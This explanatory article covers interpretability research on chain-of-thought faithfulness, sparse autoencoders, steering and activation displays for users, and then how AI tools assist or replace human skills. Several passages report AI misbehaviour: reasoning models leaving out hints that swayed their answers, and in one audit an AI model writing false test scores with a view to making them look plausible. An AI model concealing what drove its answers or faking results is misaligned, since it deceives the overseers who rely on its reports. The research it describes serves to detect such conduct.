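Researchers can see only part of what happens inside a language model, but that part includes some things that never appear in its answer. Displays built on this research have brought users' impressions of a chatbot somewhat closer to what the researchers measured inside it. The studies so far have not tested whether such displays help users spot wrong answers.

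An explanation can help a user check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the system reached it. But the tenant who was told "two months" also wanted to know why the answer had changed. For that she needs a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the output. She could look for it in the model's written account of its reasoning. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations.

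### Asking the model

The easiest approach is to ask the chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reason it gives may be plausible without being true, because it produces that reply in the same way as any other text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, call language models "highly unreliable" at describing how they arrived at their own output. For example, the chatbot might cite a statute to the tenant when the stored note about Scotland had changed its answer.

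A chain of thought looks more trustworthy because the model writes it before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. To test its faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a hint, then answers them again with a hint pointing to an option it didn't choose. It switches to the hinted option on 50 of them. Rerunning the questions without the hint would have produced 10 switches to that option by chance, so the hint probably caused about 40. If only 20 of the chains of thought mention the hint, then at most half of those 40 answers came with a faithful account of why they changed.

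In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind and found that reasoning models usually did not mention the hints they had used. A user therefore cannot treat a chain of thought as a complete list of what influenced the answer. The omissions do not show that the rest of the text was false. Even a model that mentioned every hint could omit other influences, since the tests cover only the hints researchers planted.

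A chain of thought is probably more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, or successive stages of calculation, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next fragment of text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that a model can partly get around this limit by writing its reasoning down. If it multiplies two long numbers in written steps, the final result depends on the partial results it wrote. A short question about a notice period may need no written steps, so any that the model does write could have little effect on the answer.

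Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary may omit factors that influenced the answer, even if the original text mentioned them, and it cannot recover any that the original left out. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Taking activations apart

Unlike a report, activations can't have something left out to make them sound more plausible, but they are hard to interpret. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every fragment of text. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open-weight model that Chen and colleagues used, each list has 5,120 numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one thing.

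Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list of activations, that correspond to concepts. Such a direction is called a feature, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Networks seem to hold many more features than there are numbers in the list by letting the directions overlap.

In a very small model whose activations are just two numbers, (1, 0) might stand for "law", (0, 1) for "Scotland" and (0.8, 0.6) for "rent". Activations of (4, 3) could then mean either 4 units of "law" and 3 of "Scotland", or 5 units of "rent".

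A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to choose between such descriptions. Its first half turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the activations from that list. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. In the example, the autoencoder would favour "rent", because one feature is enough. The description with fewer features is a reasonable guess, since most concepts are irrelevant to any particular text, but the training never checks which description the language model relies on. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that the list of features found this way may be incomplete.

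Circuit tracing adds the connections between features, producing a diagram of which ones strengthened or weakened which others as the model reached a particular answer. If the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the diagram might show features for webs activating one for spiders, which makes "8" a more likely answer. Anthropic's researchers published the method in 2025 and reported that it gave them a satisfying account for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Even a good diagram covers only one answer to one prompt, so it would not show the tenant what the model will do with her next question.

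### When a label does not match the effect

Features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts in which a feature is most active and name it after what those texts have in common. To test the name, they steer the model by adding more of the feature's direction to the activations or removing some, and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that one such test can be misleading. They studied a feature in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that was most active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding a moderate amount of the feature made the model speak like a contemplative philosopher, and adding a large amount removed the disclaimers completely. The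 feature's label described the texts in which it was normally active, but not what it would do at other strengths.

Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so some of this change was the model breaking down. The evidence from a second model, Gemma-2-2B, is clearer. Subtracting some of a similar feature in that model replaced the disclaimers with coherent answers in the voice of a collective "we". Nobody knows how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no further coherent example, but steering strong enough to change the model's style had usually already damaged its text.

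Testing features one at a time can also miss effects they have only in combination. Suppressing any one of three features in the Qwen model left its recipes and its instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three sometimes turned parts of these outputs into placeholder text. By a strict count, this happened in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

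Other researchers have also found that a feature's effect on the output can differ from what the texts that activate it suggest. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wanted to control personality traits such as extraversion. They first selected features that responded to descriptions of a trait, then kept only those that changed the model's answers steadily in the expected direction.

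Steering works better when features have better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen named features by matching them to tags that people had put on online forum posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering worked nearly as well as a common method of lightly retraining the model, which was much better than earlier results had suggested, but still not as well as prompting. A user who wants a poem about baseball would therefore do better to ask for one than to turn up the model's baseball feature, even if she could.

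### Words a model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from words and looked for the pattern of activations that corresponds to each one. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, names a pattern after the word it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. To find these patterns, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations at each layer would affect the scores of later words. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts because a pattern might lead to a word in one particular text by accident.

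The lens gives a ranked list of words when applied to a model partway through its processing, and these words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but the lens listed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

A word on the list could be a by-product that has no influence on the answer, so the researchers also swapped patterns. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude normally answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list before it answers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

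The tenant lacks this kind of evidence. If a J-lens reading of her conversation listed "Scotland" just before the answer, she could suspect that the model's assumption about her country had determined the answer. If replacing "Scotland" with "England" then changed "two months" to "one month", she would have good evidence for that suspicion without having to ask the chatbot for its reasons.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these patterns can describe. It never made up more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so by that measure the lens misses at least nine-tenths of what is there. But the J-space influences the model's answers more than its size suggests. For various concepts, the researchers split the model's full representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of it, and the rest. They then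 used each part, at equal strength, to try to change which item the model named when asked to think of, say, a sport. The part inside the J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

The remaining activity does matter for other tasks. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The J-lens therefore reveals a lot about reasoning that passes through intermediate concepts and very little about how the model produces a grammatical sentence, so no single percentage can describe how much of a model's working it reveals.

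The same research helps explain why a model's own account is incomplete. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern inside the model with the "French" one. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks depended on the passage's language, but Claude used different information to continue the passage than to answer questions about it. Its answers to a user would therefore not have shown what guided its writing.

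In another test, the researchers planted the pattern for a concept such as "lightning" while Claude was reading a question about whether a thought had been injected into it. Claude named the concept in most trials. A model can therefore report some of its internal state correctly, but a user cannot tell from the report whether she has asked about a part it can report correctly.

Reading the words still takes interpretation. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the false values. The word "realistic" appeared as the model decided to make the edit, which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that it meant the false data to look plausible. That may be right, but a single word does not show who intends what. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to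 a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### The first displays for users

All of these tools are for researchers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, an early display for everyone else. It sat next to an ordinary chat window and showed what LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations indicated about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, updating as the conversation went on.

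The readings came from linear probes. A probe works much like the neuron that controlled the staircase light, except that it turns the weighted sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user is an older adult. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played various kinds of users. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training. Real people may be harder to classify than a language model's imitation of them.

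The readings were also connected to the chatbot's behaviour. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards one kind of user or its opposite and compared the answers to 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases, where guessing would have given 50%. In one case, the shift changed the facts the chatbot gave, which is more serious than a change in tone. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

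TalkTuner let users make such changes themselves by fixing an attribute, and the chatbot then answered again. The 19 people who tried it appreciated seeing the readings, which helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Here this sense of control had some basis, because the controls did change the answers. But 16 of the 19 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology.

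A user who sees that the chatbot is treating her as a child can correct it, because she knows her age. She would find it harder to judge a reading of the chatbot's own character. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to give such readings to people writing a system prompt for their own chatbot. A circular chart showed how strongly the prompt activated each of 16 traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open-weight model. The traits were in opposing pairs, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest.

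Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Overall, people who expected more of a trait, such as empathy, tended to get higher readings for it. But they misjudged the level of 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and truthful, and less sycophantic, than the readings indicated. Their largest error was to greatly underestimate seriousness.

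Some of this may be due to the questionnaire. Each pair of traits shared one scale from 0 to 10, so a person had only about five steps to express how honest her chatbot would be, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look too extreme. The readings also tracked some traits better than others. When the researchers had another model write system prompts with five graded levels of each trait, the intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but a little over half for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination. So when a person and the display disagreed about whether her chatbot would be truthful, the display may have been wrong.

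Forty-two of the 80 participants saw the chart before they chatted. They rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but they did not revise their prompts more often than the others and ended up with similar chatbots. They also felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards than the others did (5.60 against 5.13), but the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ reliably between the groups, so the evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. If it did raise trust, that would be worrying, because nothing else improved.

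### A display that follows the conversation

A chart based only on the system prompt goes out of date as people chat. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the same researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a display that updates after every message and tested it with 246 people. They used a somewhat larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

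The researchers first found a direction in the activations for each trait. They had a language model write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite. They combined these with 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job, to get 400 responses. Another language model rated the responses, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the intended trait or its opposite. They then averaged the activations over the remaining responses in each group and subtracted the opposite's average from the trait's. The difference is the trait vector, written **v**. For empathy, it points from the typical activations behind cold answers to the typical activations behind warm ones.

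To score the chatbot during a conversation, they took its activations **a** at the last fragment before its reply and calculated

s = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The dot product **a** · **v** multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and |**v**|² is the squared length of **v**. With **v** = (3, 4) and **a** = (6, 2), the dot product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 26 and the squared length is 3² + 4² = 25, so s = 26/25 = 1.04. The activations therefore contain slightly more than one whole trait vector. Subtracting 1.04 × (3, 4) = (3.12, 4.16) leaves (2.88, −2.16), which is at right angles to **v** and so has no effect on the score. A negative score means the activations point towards the opposite trait.

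The same score s can mean different things for different traits, so the researchers scaled it before displaying it. They ran simulated conversations designed to push each trait as far as possible in both directions, then divided s by the most extreme score they found for that trait. If the highest empathy score had been 1.3, a score of 1.04 would appear as 80% empathetic. The 80% is a percentage of the test maximum, not the probability that the chatbot is empathetic or the share of its answers that are.

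To validate the scores, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts per trait, ten for each level of intensity from 1 to 10. The intended level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores for each of the six traits, a clear improvement on the earlier display. Three people, one of them an author, rated 60 of these prompts without being told the intended level, and their ratings differed from it by about one point on average. The researchers also tested whether single messages could change the scores during a conversation. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by an average of 0.66, on a scale from −1 to 1, with one of the study's two system prompts. Messages meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

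Each participant had two sessions, one with a helpful assistant and the other with a bold role-playing character. In each session, they read the system prompt, predicted the six traits, chatted for ten minutes about anything they liked and then rated the traits again. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions of the screen:

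- 81 people saw only the names and definitions of the traits.
- 85 people saw a circular chart calculated from the system prompt, which never changed.
- 80 people saw the chart update after each message. A second panel traced one trait over the whole conversation, and a notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" pointed out the trait that had just changed most.

To measure error, the researchers squared the gap between a person's rating and the score on each of the six traits, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large misses more weight. In the first session, predictions from the system prompt had an error of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. Chatting did not help, as ratings after the conversation had errors of 0.64 and 0.69 when compared with the average score over the whole chat.

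In the second session, people with a display did better. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's errors varied.

| Users' rating, and the score it was compared with | Improvement with either display over none | Further improvement when the display updated |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the chat, against the score from the system prompt | 0.49 | Both groups saw the same chart at this point |
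| Rating after the chat, against the average score | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Rating after the chat, against the final score | 0.35 | No reliable difference |

An improvement of 0.36 is modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the display had no benefit. The display mainly helped people who chatted with the role-playing character, whose scores varied more.

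The display may also have kept people from becoming overconfident. People without one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, although their ratings of its behaviour had not become more accurate. Neither group with a display showed such an increase. Other experiments have also found that using a chatbot made people more confident than their results justified. But the increase in this study only just reached statistical significance, and an increase in one group but not the others is not strong evidence that the groups differed. Karny and colleagues had also not registered their hypotheses in advance.

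### How far to trust the readings

The study compared users' ratings with the same activation scores that the display showed. People with a display could see the chart while they made their predictions before the chat, so much of the improvement at that stage may have come from copying it. Karny and colleagues reply that the final ratings required more than copying because people had to judge the chatbot over a whole conversation. That is fair, but someone who averaged the readings in her head would still have scored well without learning anything about the chatbot's answers.

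One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, looked at the display and decided to go by the text instead. The replies seemed "very kind and empathetic", so P224 gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the researchers counted P224's rating as a very large error. Karny and colleagues argue that activations can reveal a disposition that the text hides, and that may have happened here. It is also possible that the replies were kind and the score was wrong. The study does not show which is true, because no independent readers rated the replies.

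The validation leaves the same question open. It shows that the scores rise when a system prompt instructs the chatbot to show more of a trait, but not that they track how the chatbot treats someone who asks about friendship. A stricter test would have people rate the chatbot from the conversations without seeing the scores, or check whether a high sycophancy score predicts that the chatbot will give in when a user insists on something false.

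In other cases the score clearly reflected something real. P146's chart never changed and showed a mildly empathetic reading, but P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The hidden score had turned sharply negative when the conversation moved to retirement savings, so the user's impression agreed with the activations and the outdated chart was misleading. P229, whose chart did update, watched it swing from question to question and ended up with a rating close to the average score.

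Someone also has to choose the traits in advance, so a display with six traits cannot show any others, even if the activations contain clear evidence of them. Researchers can look for concepts that nobody has named yet, and some have taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess network, but this takes far more work than reading a chart. None of the six traits would have helped the tenant much. The display defines honesty as the opposite of flattery, so the chatbot could have scored as perfectly honest while telling her the wrong notice period.

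It is unknown whether such a display would work with the largest models. Karny and colleagues say that their trait vectors apply only to the model they studied, which they chose partly because it was small enough to respond quickly. Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude shows that researchers can read meaningful patterns in much larger systems using a different method, but they did not test whether the readings help ordinary users.

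With most of those systems, only the company can read the activations. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could quietly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its chatbot's answers seem more reliable. A user with the skill could recalculate the score for an open-weight model running at home, but would have to trust the chart for a closed one.

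## When does a tool assist a skill, and when does it replace it?

A tool that improves a person's work can make her better or worse at doing it alone, or leave her skill unchanged. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the work she still does herself. The tool's opacity matters less, because a person can learn a method from a chatbot without learning anything about how the chatbot works.

### The abacus and the calculator

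People who calculate with an abacus slide beads along wires, and the positions of the beads show each stage of the calculation. With enough practice, they can calculate without the abacus by moving imaginary beads. A calculator shows only the result. Someone can type in 1,237 × 456, get 564,072, and go on using the calculator for years without learning to multiply.

In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, divided the tools people think with into two classes. Users learn from "complementary" artifacts, such as the abacus, the slide rule and the map, and with practice can eventually do without them. "Competitive" artifacts, such as the mechanical calculator, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems, improve our performance while we have them, but without them, he wrote, we are "no better than when we started".

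The philosopher John Danaher defined this distinction more sharply in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An artifact is complementary if someone who has mastered it can do the task about as well with a mental version of it. It is competitive if someone who loses it is no better at the task than before she had it, and possibly worse.

Danaher doubted that all tools fit these classes, and suspected that they form a spectrum. He compared Krakauer's complementary artifacts to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which are meant to be removed. By contrast, he thinks much better with a notepad and pen and never expects to do without them, but they don't do his thinking for him. Krakauer's definition of competitive artifacts would group the notepad with the calculator, so Danaher proposed a separate category for "truly complementary" tools.

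In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish two kinds of effects that a technology can have. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is working with it, and effects *of* a technology are changes in her abilities that remain when she works without it. The same tool can have both, and they argue that both depend on how mindfully she uses it.

### Taking the tool away

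The simplest way to find out whether a tool has assisted or replaced a skill is to take the tool away and see what the person can do. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) formalizes this test by defining a use of AI as complementary if it increases someone's ability to do the task unaided.

Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 on a test by herself and 85 with an AI system, a gain of 25 points. She uses the system at work for a year, then takes an equally hard test without it. A colleague who also started at 60 spent the year translating without AI and now scores 70.

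| Her score alone after a year | Change since the start | Difference from her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | +15 | +5 |
| 60 | 0 | −10 |
| 50 | −10 | −20 |

If she scores 75, her skill has improved, and the system seems to have taught her more than ordinary practice would have. If she scores 60, the system improved her translations but had no lasting effect on her skill. She is no worse than when she started, but she has missed the 10 points her colleague gained. If she scores 50, she has lost some of her skill, which is called deskilling.

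Both comparisons are necessary. If her colleague had reached 80, even a score of 75 would suggest that the system had slowed her learning. If translators who took the year off also fell from 60 to 50, a score of 50 would mean only that using the system was no better for her skill than not translating at all. A real study would need many translators, since two people can differ for many reasons.

With the system, she might still score 85 in all three cases. If so, neither she nor her clients could tell from her work which had happened.

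### Looking at what the person still does

Testing someone without the tool reveals a loss of skill only after it has happened. One can also ask beforehand which abilities she will still practice when using the tool.

The philosopher Marco Fasoli compares a map with satellite navigation. Both help people find their way, but a map reader has to match the map to the streets around her, keep track of where she is and choose a route. A driver with satellite navigation only has to enter the destination, tell left from right and turn at the right moment. Fasoli calls the map complementary, because it works together with the user's sense of direction, and satellite navigation substitutive, because it does most of that work for the user. He calls a tool constitutive if the task is impossible without it, as reading is without a text.

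One tool can do several of these things at once. A recipe is constitutive because the cook reads it, and substitutive because she doesn't have to remember the ingredients. How a person uses a tool also matters. Fasoli describes a traveller who memorises a route from a map, finds his way by memory and landmarks, and checks his satellite navigation once or twice. The traveller still exercises his sense of direction, although Fasoli expects most people to let the device do as much as it can.

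A chatbot can be used in more ways. If the translator asks for a finished translation and corrects it, she practises reading both languages and spotting mistakes, but does much less searching for the right phrase herself. If she writes her own translation and asks for criticism, she practises all three. If she also lets the chatbot choose a formal or friendly tone, she gives up part of the decision about what to aim for.

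Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, considers this last step the most serious. He divides a task into memory, operations and policy, where policy includes choosing the goal. If a tool takes over policy as well, he argues, the person becomes an instrument of the tool. He expects this to be hard to reverse, because the person could not learn everything the tool uses to make its choices. His claim seems too strong for the translator, who could choose the tone of her next text without understanding how the chatbot chose the last one. It is more plausible for someone who no longer knows enough about the work to form her own goal.

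Looking at which abilities a task exercises can give a different answer from testing what a person can do without the tool. An adult who learned arithmetic at school may use a calculator for decades. The calculator does the multiplication, so by the first test it replaces her skill. But she can still multiply by hand without it, perhaps slowly, so she has not lost the skill.

A tool can also assist a skill without improving it. In another of Fasoli's examples, someone leaves a rented DVD on her desk to remind her to return it. She still has to remember why it is there, so the DVD works with her memory instead of replacing it. But if she puts it back on the shelf, her memory is no better than before. Fasoli would call the DVD complementary, but Krakauer would not, because he uses the word for tools that leave their users with a lasting skill.

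If the answers differ, the test without the tool is better evidence of what she can do now, while the abilities she still uses are a better clue to what she will be able to do later. That clue is imperfect, because some skills survive years of disuse and others fade quickly.

### Does an opaque tool erode skill?

Krakauer argues that opacity makes a tool more likely to destroy a skill. He defines a tool's transparency as how much of its working a user can reconstruct mentally. Transparency is high for an abacus or a map and low for satellite navigation. A tool can be opaque because it hides its method or because the method is too large to learn, as with a language model.

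He puts this into a mathematical model. The skill *s* and the transparency τ both run from 0 to 1, and *x* is the share of the steps that the user hands to the tool. Her skill changes at the rate

*r*(1 − *x*)(τ − *s*) − μ*xs*

The first term is what she learns from the steps she does herself, and the second is what she forgets by handing over the rest. Krakauer sets *r* to 1 and μ to 1.2. Suppose her skill is 0.6 and the tool is fully transparent, so τ is 1. If she hands over a fifth of the steps, the rate is 0.8 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.176, and her skill grows. If she hands over four-fifths, the rate is 0.2 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.496, and her skill shrinks.

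A second equation makes *x* rise when the tool is widely available and her skill is low. Using the tool can then lower her skill, which leads her to use it more. Two people with the same tool can therefore end up in opposite states, depending on how skilled they were at the start. On a scale where 1 means the tool is always available, a complete beginner with a transparent tool ends up dependent once availability exceeds about 0.38, and a well-trained person only above about 0.87. Krakauer concludes that people should learn arithmetic before they get calculators, and programming before they get coding agents.

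The advice is sensible, but the thresholds come from values that Krakauer chose for the model, not from measurements. He says no study has yet measured the model's main quantities together in one group of people.

Krakauer's claim about opacity is weaker still. He says that a sufficiently opaque tool will erode anyone's skill, however good they were to begin with. Suppose a navigator with a skill of 0.6 uses a device with a transparency of 0.25, his estimate for satellite navigation. If she hands over a fifth of the steps, the learning term in his formula is 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.6) = −0.28. Finding her own way for most of the journey would then make her worse at it. Krakauer avoids this in his calculations by capping her initial skill at 0.25, because "a user cannot start above what the tool exposes". But she could have learned to navigate years before she bought the device. The predicted loss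 of skill follows from the model's initial assumption that the device limits what she can know.

Krakauer also points to evidence that map readers and satellite-navigation users differ in how well they remember the same routes. He thinks this counts against the simple rule "use it or lose it", because equal use should cause equal loss. But although the two groups use their tools equally, only the map readers practise finding their way, which could explain the difference even if both tools were equally transparent.

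His calculator example supports the same conclusion. He uses a threshold of 0.87 to explain why trained adults keep their arithmetic, but that threshold applies to a fully transparent tool. A calculator shows almost none of its method, and these adults keep their arithmetic anyway. Opacity prevents people from learning by copying the tool, but they can still keep a skill they learned elsewhere if they practise it often enough.

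### Learning from a tool that nobody can explain

A model can give an answer without showing a method. If the translator asks a chatbot for 1,237 × 456 and gets only "564,072", she learns no more than she would from a calculator. But she can ask how to work it out on paper. She might get instructions to multiply 1,237 by 400, by 50 and by 6, which gives 494,800, 61,850 and 7,422, and then to add the results. She can practise the same steps on other numbers until she no longer needs to ask.

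She doesn't need to know whether the network used these steps to reach its own answer. Human teachers can also show pupils long multiplication without knowing how their own brains recognise the digits. She needs a method that works and is small enough to learn. If the chatbot teaches her a wrong method, she can find out by comparing a few results with a calculator's.

In 2016 Krakauer listed machine learning among the competitive artifacts, but he now places language models in two positions, depending on how people use them. In his illustrative numbers, a user can learn about 1,000 "blocks" of information. She can therefore learn a method that she reconstructs and verifies, which takes up 200 blocks, but not the whole language model, which would take up 500 million.

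Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, proposes two ways that working with a computer can leave a lasting skill. The computer can stretch an existing skill by making new demands on it, or the user can internalise something she first did with the computer's help. Both require her to do some of the work. If she read a clear explanation of long multiplication and then asked the computer for the next answer, she would exercise her reading more than her arithmetic.

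Some answers have no short method behind them, or none that anyone has found. For example, an amateur may not be able to draw any rule from an excellent move that a chess engine recommends. In such cases, the network's opacity limits what she can learn, even if she picks up something by playing on.

### Why replacement is often no loss

The worry that tools erode skills is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. Few people now regret the invention of writing. Danaher argues that books changed what was worth remembering more than they ruined memory, and that they gave people time for other things.

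Even a to-do list adds work as well as removing it, because its user has to write it, keep it somewhere and remember to look at it. She may get worse at remembering errands and better at planning her week. Fasoli similarly thinks calculators can be a real gain when they do the arithmetic inside a harder mathematical problem, and that nobody needs to regret forgetting phone numbers.

Danaher accepts this only up to a point. Earlier tools turned out well, but the next one may not, especially if it can do most kinds of mental work at once. People who stopped memorising long texts could turn to other work that needed a human mind. If AI systems became better than people at all such work, there might be nothing comparable to turn to.

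A deeper reply is that the test without the tool measures the wrong thing. In the 1990s, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* summarises this view as saying that a mind is a hybrid system that includes the tools that help us think. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) says that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, the translator's real score would be 85, and testing her without the AI system would be a bit like testing her without part of her memory.

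Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, makes a similar argument about a student with a well-organised notebook on the Norman Conquest. Schools usually count only what is in her head as learned, but he suggests that the student and her notebook have learned something together. In his view, what matters is how easily she can find and use the information, not whether it is in her head or in the notebook. An engineer designing a bridge works with tables, drawings and software, so an exam that takes them all away doesn't closely resemble the job.

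This is a good reason not to treat every low score without a tool as a failure. But by Perkins's own standard, a chatbot is a worse extension of memory than a notebook, because the student wrote and organised her notes and they will read the same tomorrow, while the tenant's chatbot changed its answer within a week.

Perkins also warns against assuming that people will use a tool well just because they have it. Studies found that students mostly used word processors to correct spelling, grammar and style, while experienced writers also used them to restructure their texts, as they had already been doing by hand. Even if we score the person and the tool together, the score may depend on skills the person already had.

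Familiarity can make this dependence hard to notice. *Varieties of Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2021) calls a tool "transparent" when practised users no longer have to think about it, as when a blind person feels the pavement through a cane rather than the cane. A chatbot could become transparent in this sense while remaining opaque in Krakauer's, and the translator might then stop noticing which sentences are hers.

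### When the skill still matters

A skill that a tool has replaced can still matter because the tool may be unavailable. If the translator has her AI system for 98 jobs out of 100, letting her own score fall from 60 to 50 lowers her average by only 0.2 points, from 84.5 to 84.3. For most translators that loss would be small compared with the 25 points the system adds. The average is misleading if the tool tends to fail when the stakes are high. An airline pilot may rarely need to fly by hand, but she may need to when something has gone wrong with the autopilot.

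The tool may also be available but make a mistake. The user then needs enough skill to notice, though not always the skill that the tool replaced. Someone who can no longer do long multiplication can still see that 1,237 × 456 must be more than 1,200 × 450, or 540,000, and so reject an answer of 56,407.

Finally, people may value doing something themselves. Danaher takes this point from the philosopher Evan Selinger, whose examples include messages telling someone how much you love them. Part of the value of such a message is that the sender thought about the other person while writing it. If she lets an app write and send it, that thought is missing. Testing her without the app would not reveal this, because she may still write love letters as well as she ever did.

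## What happens to people's skills when AI does part of the work?

People who get answers from AI while learning something new often learn less than people who work it out themselves, though some AI tutors have helped students learn. Most of the evidence of reduced learning comes from tests taken minutes after a single session, but one study followed students for 30 months. There is much less evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already had.

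If a translator loses access to her AI system and translates her next contract badly, the remedy depends on the cause. She may never have learned to translate contracts because the system always did them, in which case she needs a teacher. She may once have been good at it and got worse for lack of practice, in which case she needs to practise again. Or she may be as good as ever but give up sooner because she is used to instant answers, in which case a few days without the system may be enough.

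One bad result cannot distinguish these cases, and only a later test could show whether the problem lasted.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were using Trio for the first time. Trio is a library, or collection of ready-made code, that helps Python programs do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

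People who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 than people who had not. Dividing this gap by the typical spread of scores gives an effect size of 0.738. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would beat a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. All 26 AI users finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI.

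Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, which must mean percentage points. If the 4.15-point gap were 17% of the other group's average, that group would have averaged about 24.4 points, or 90%, and the chart of average scores only goes up to 75%. However, 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. The two figures don't quite match, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

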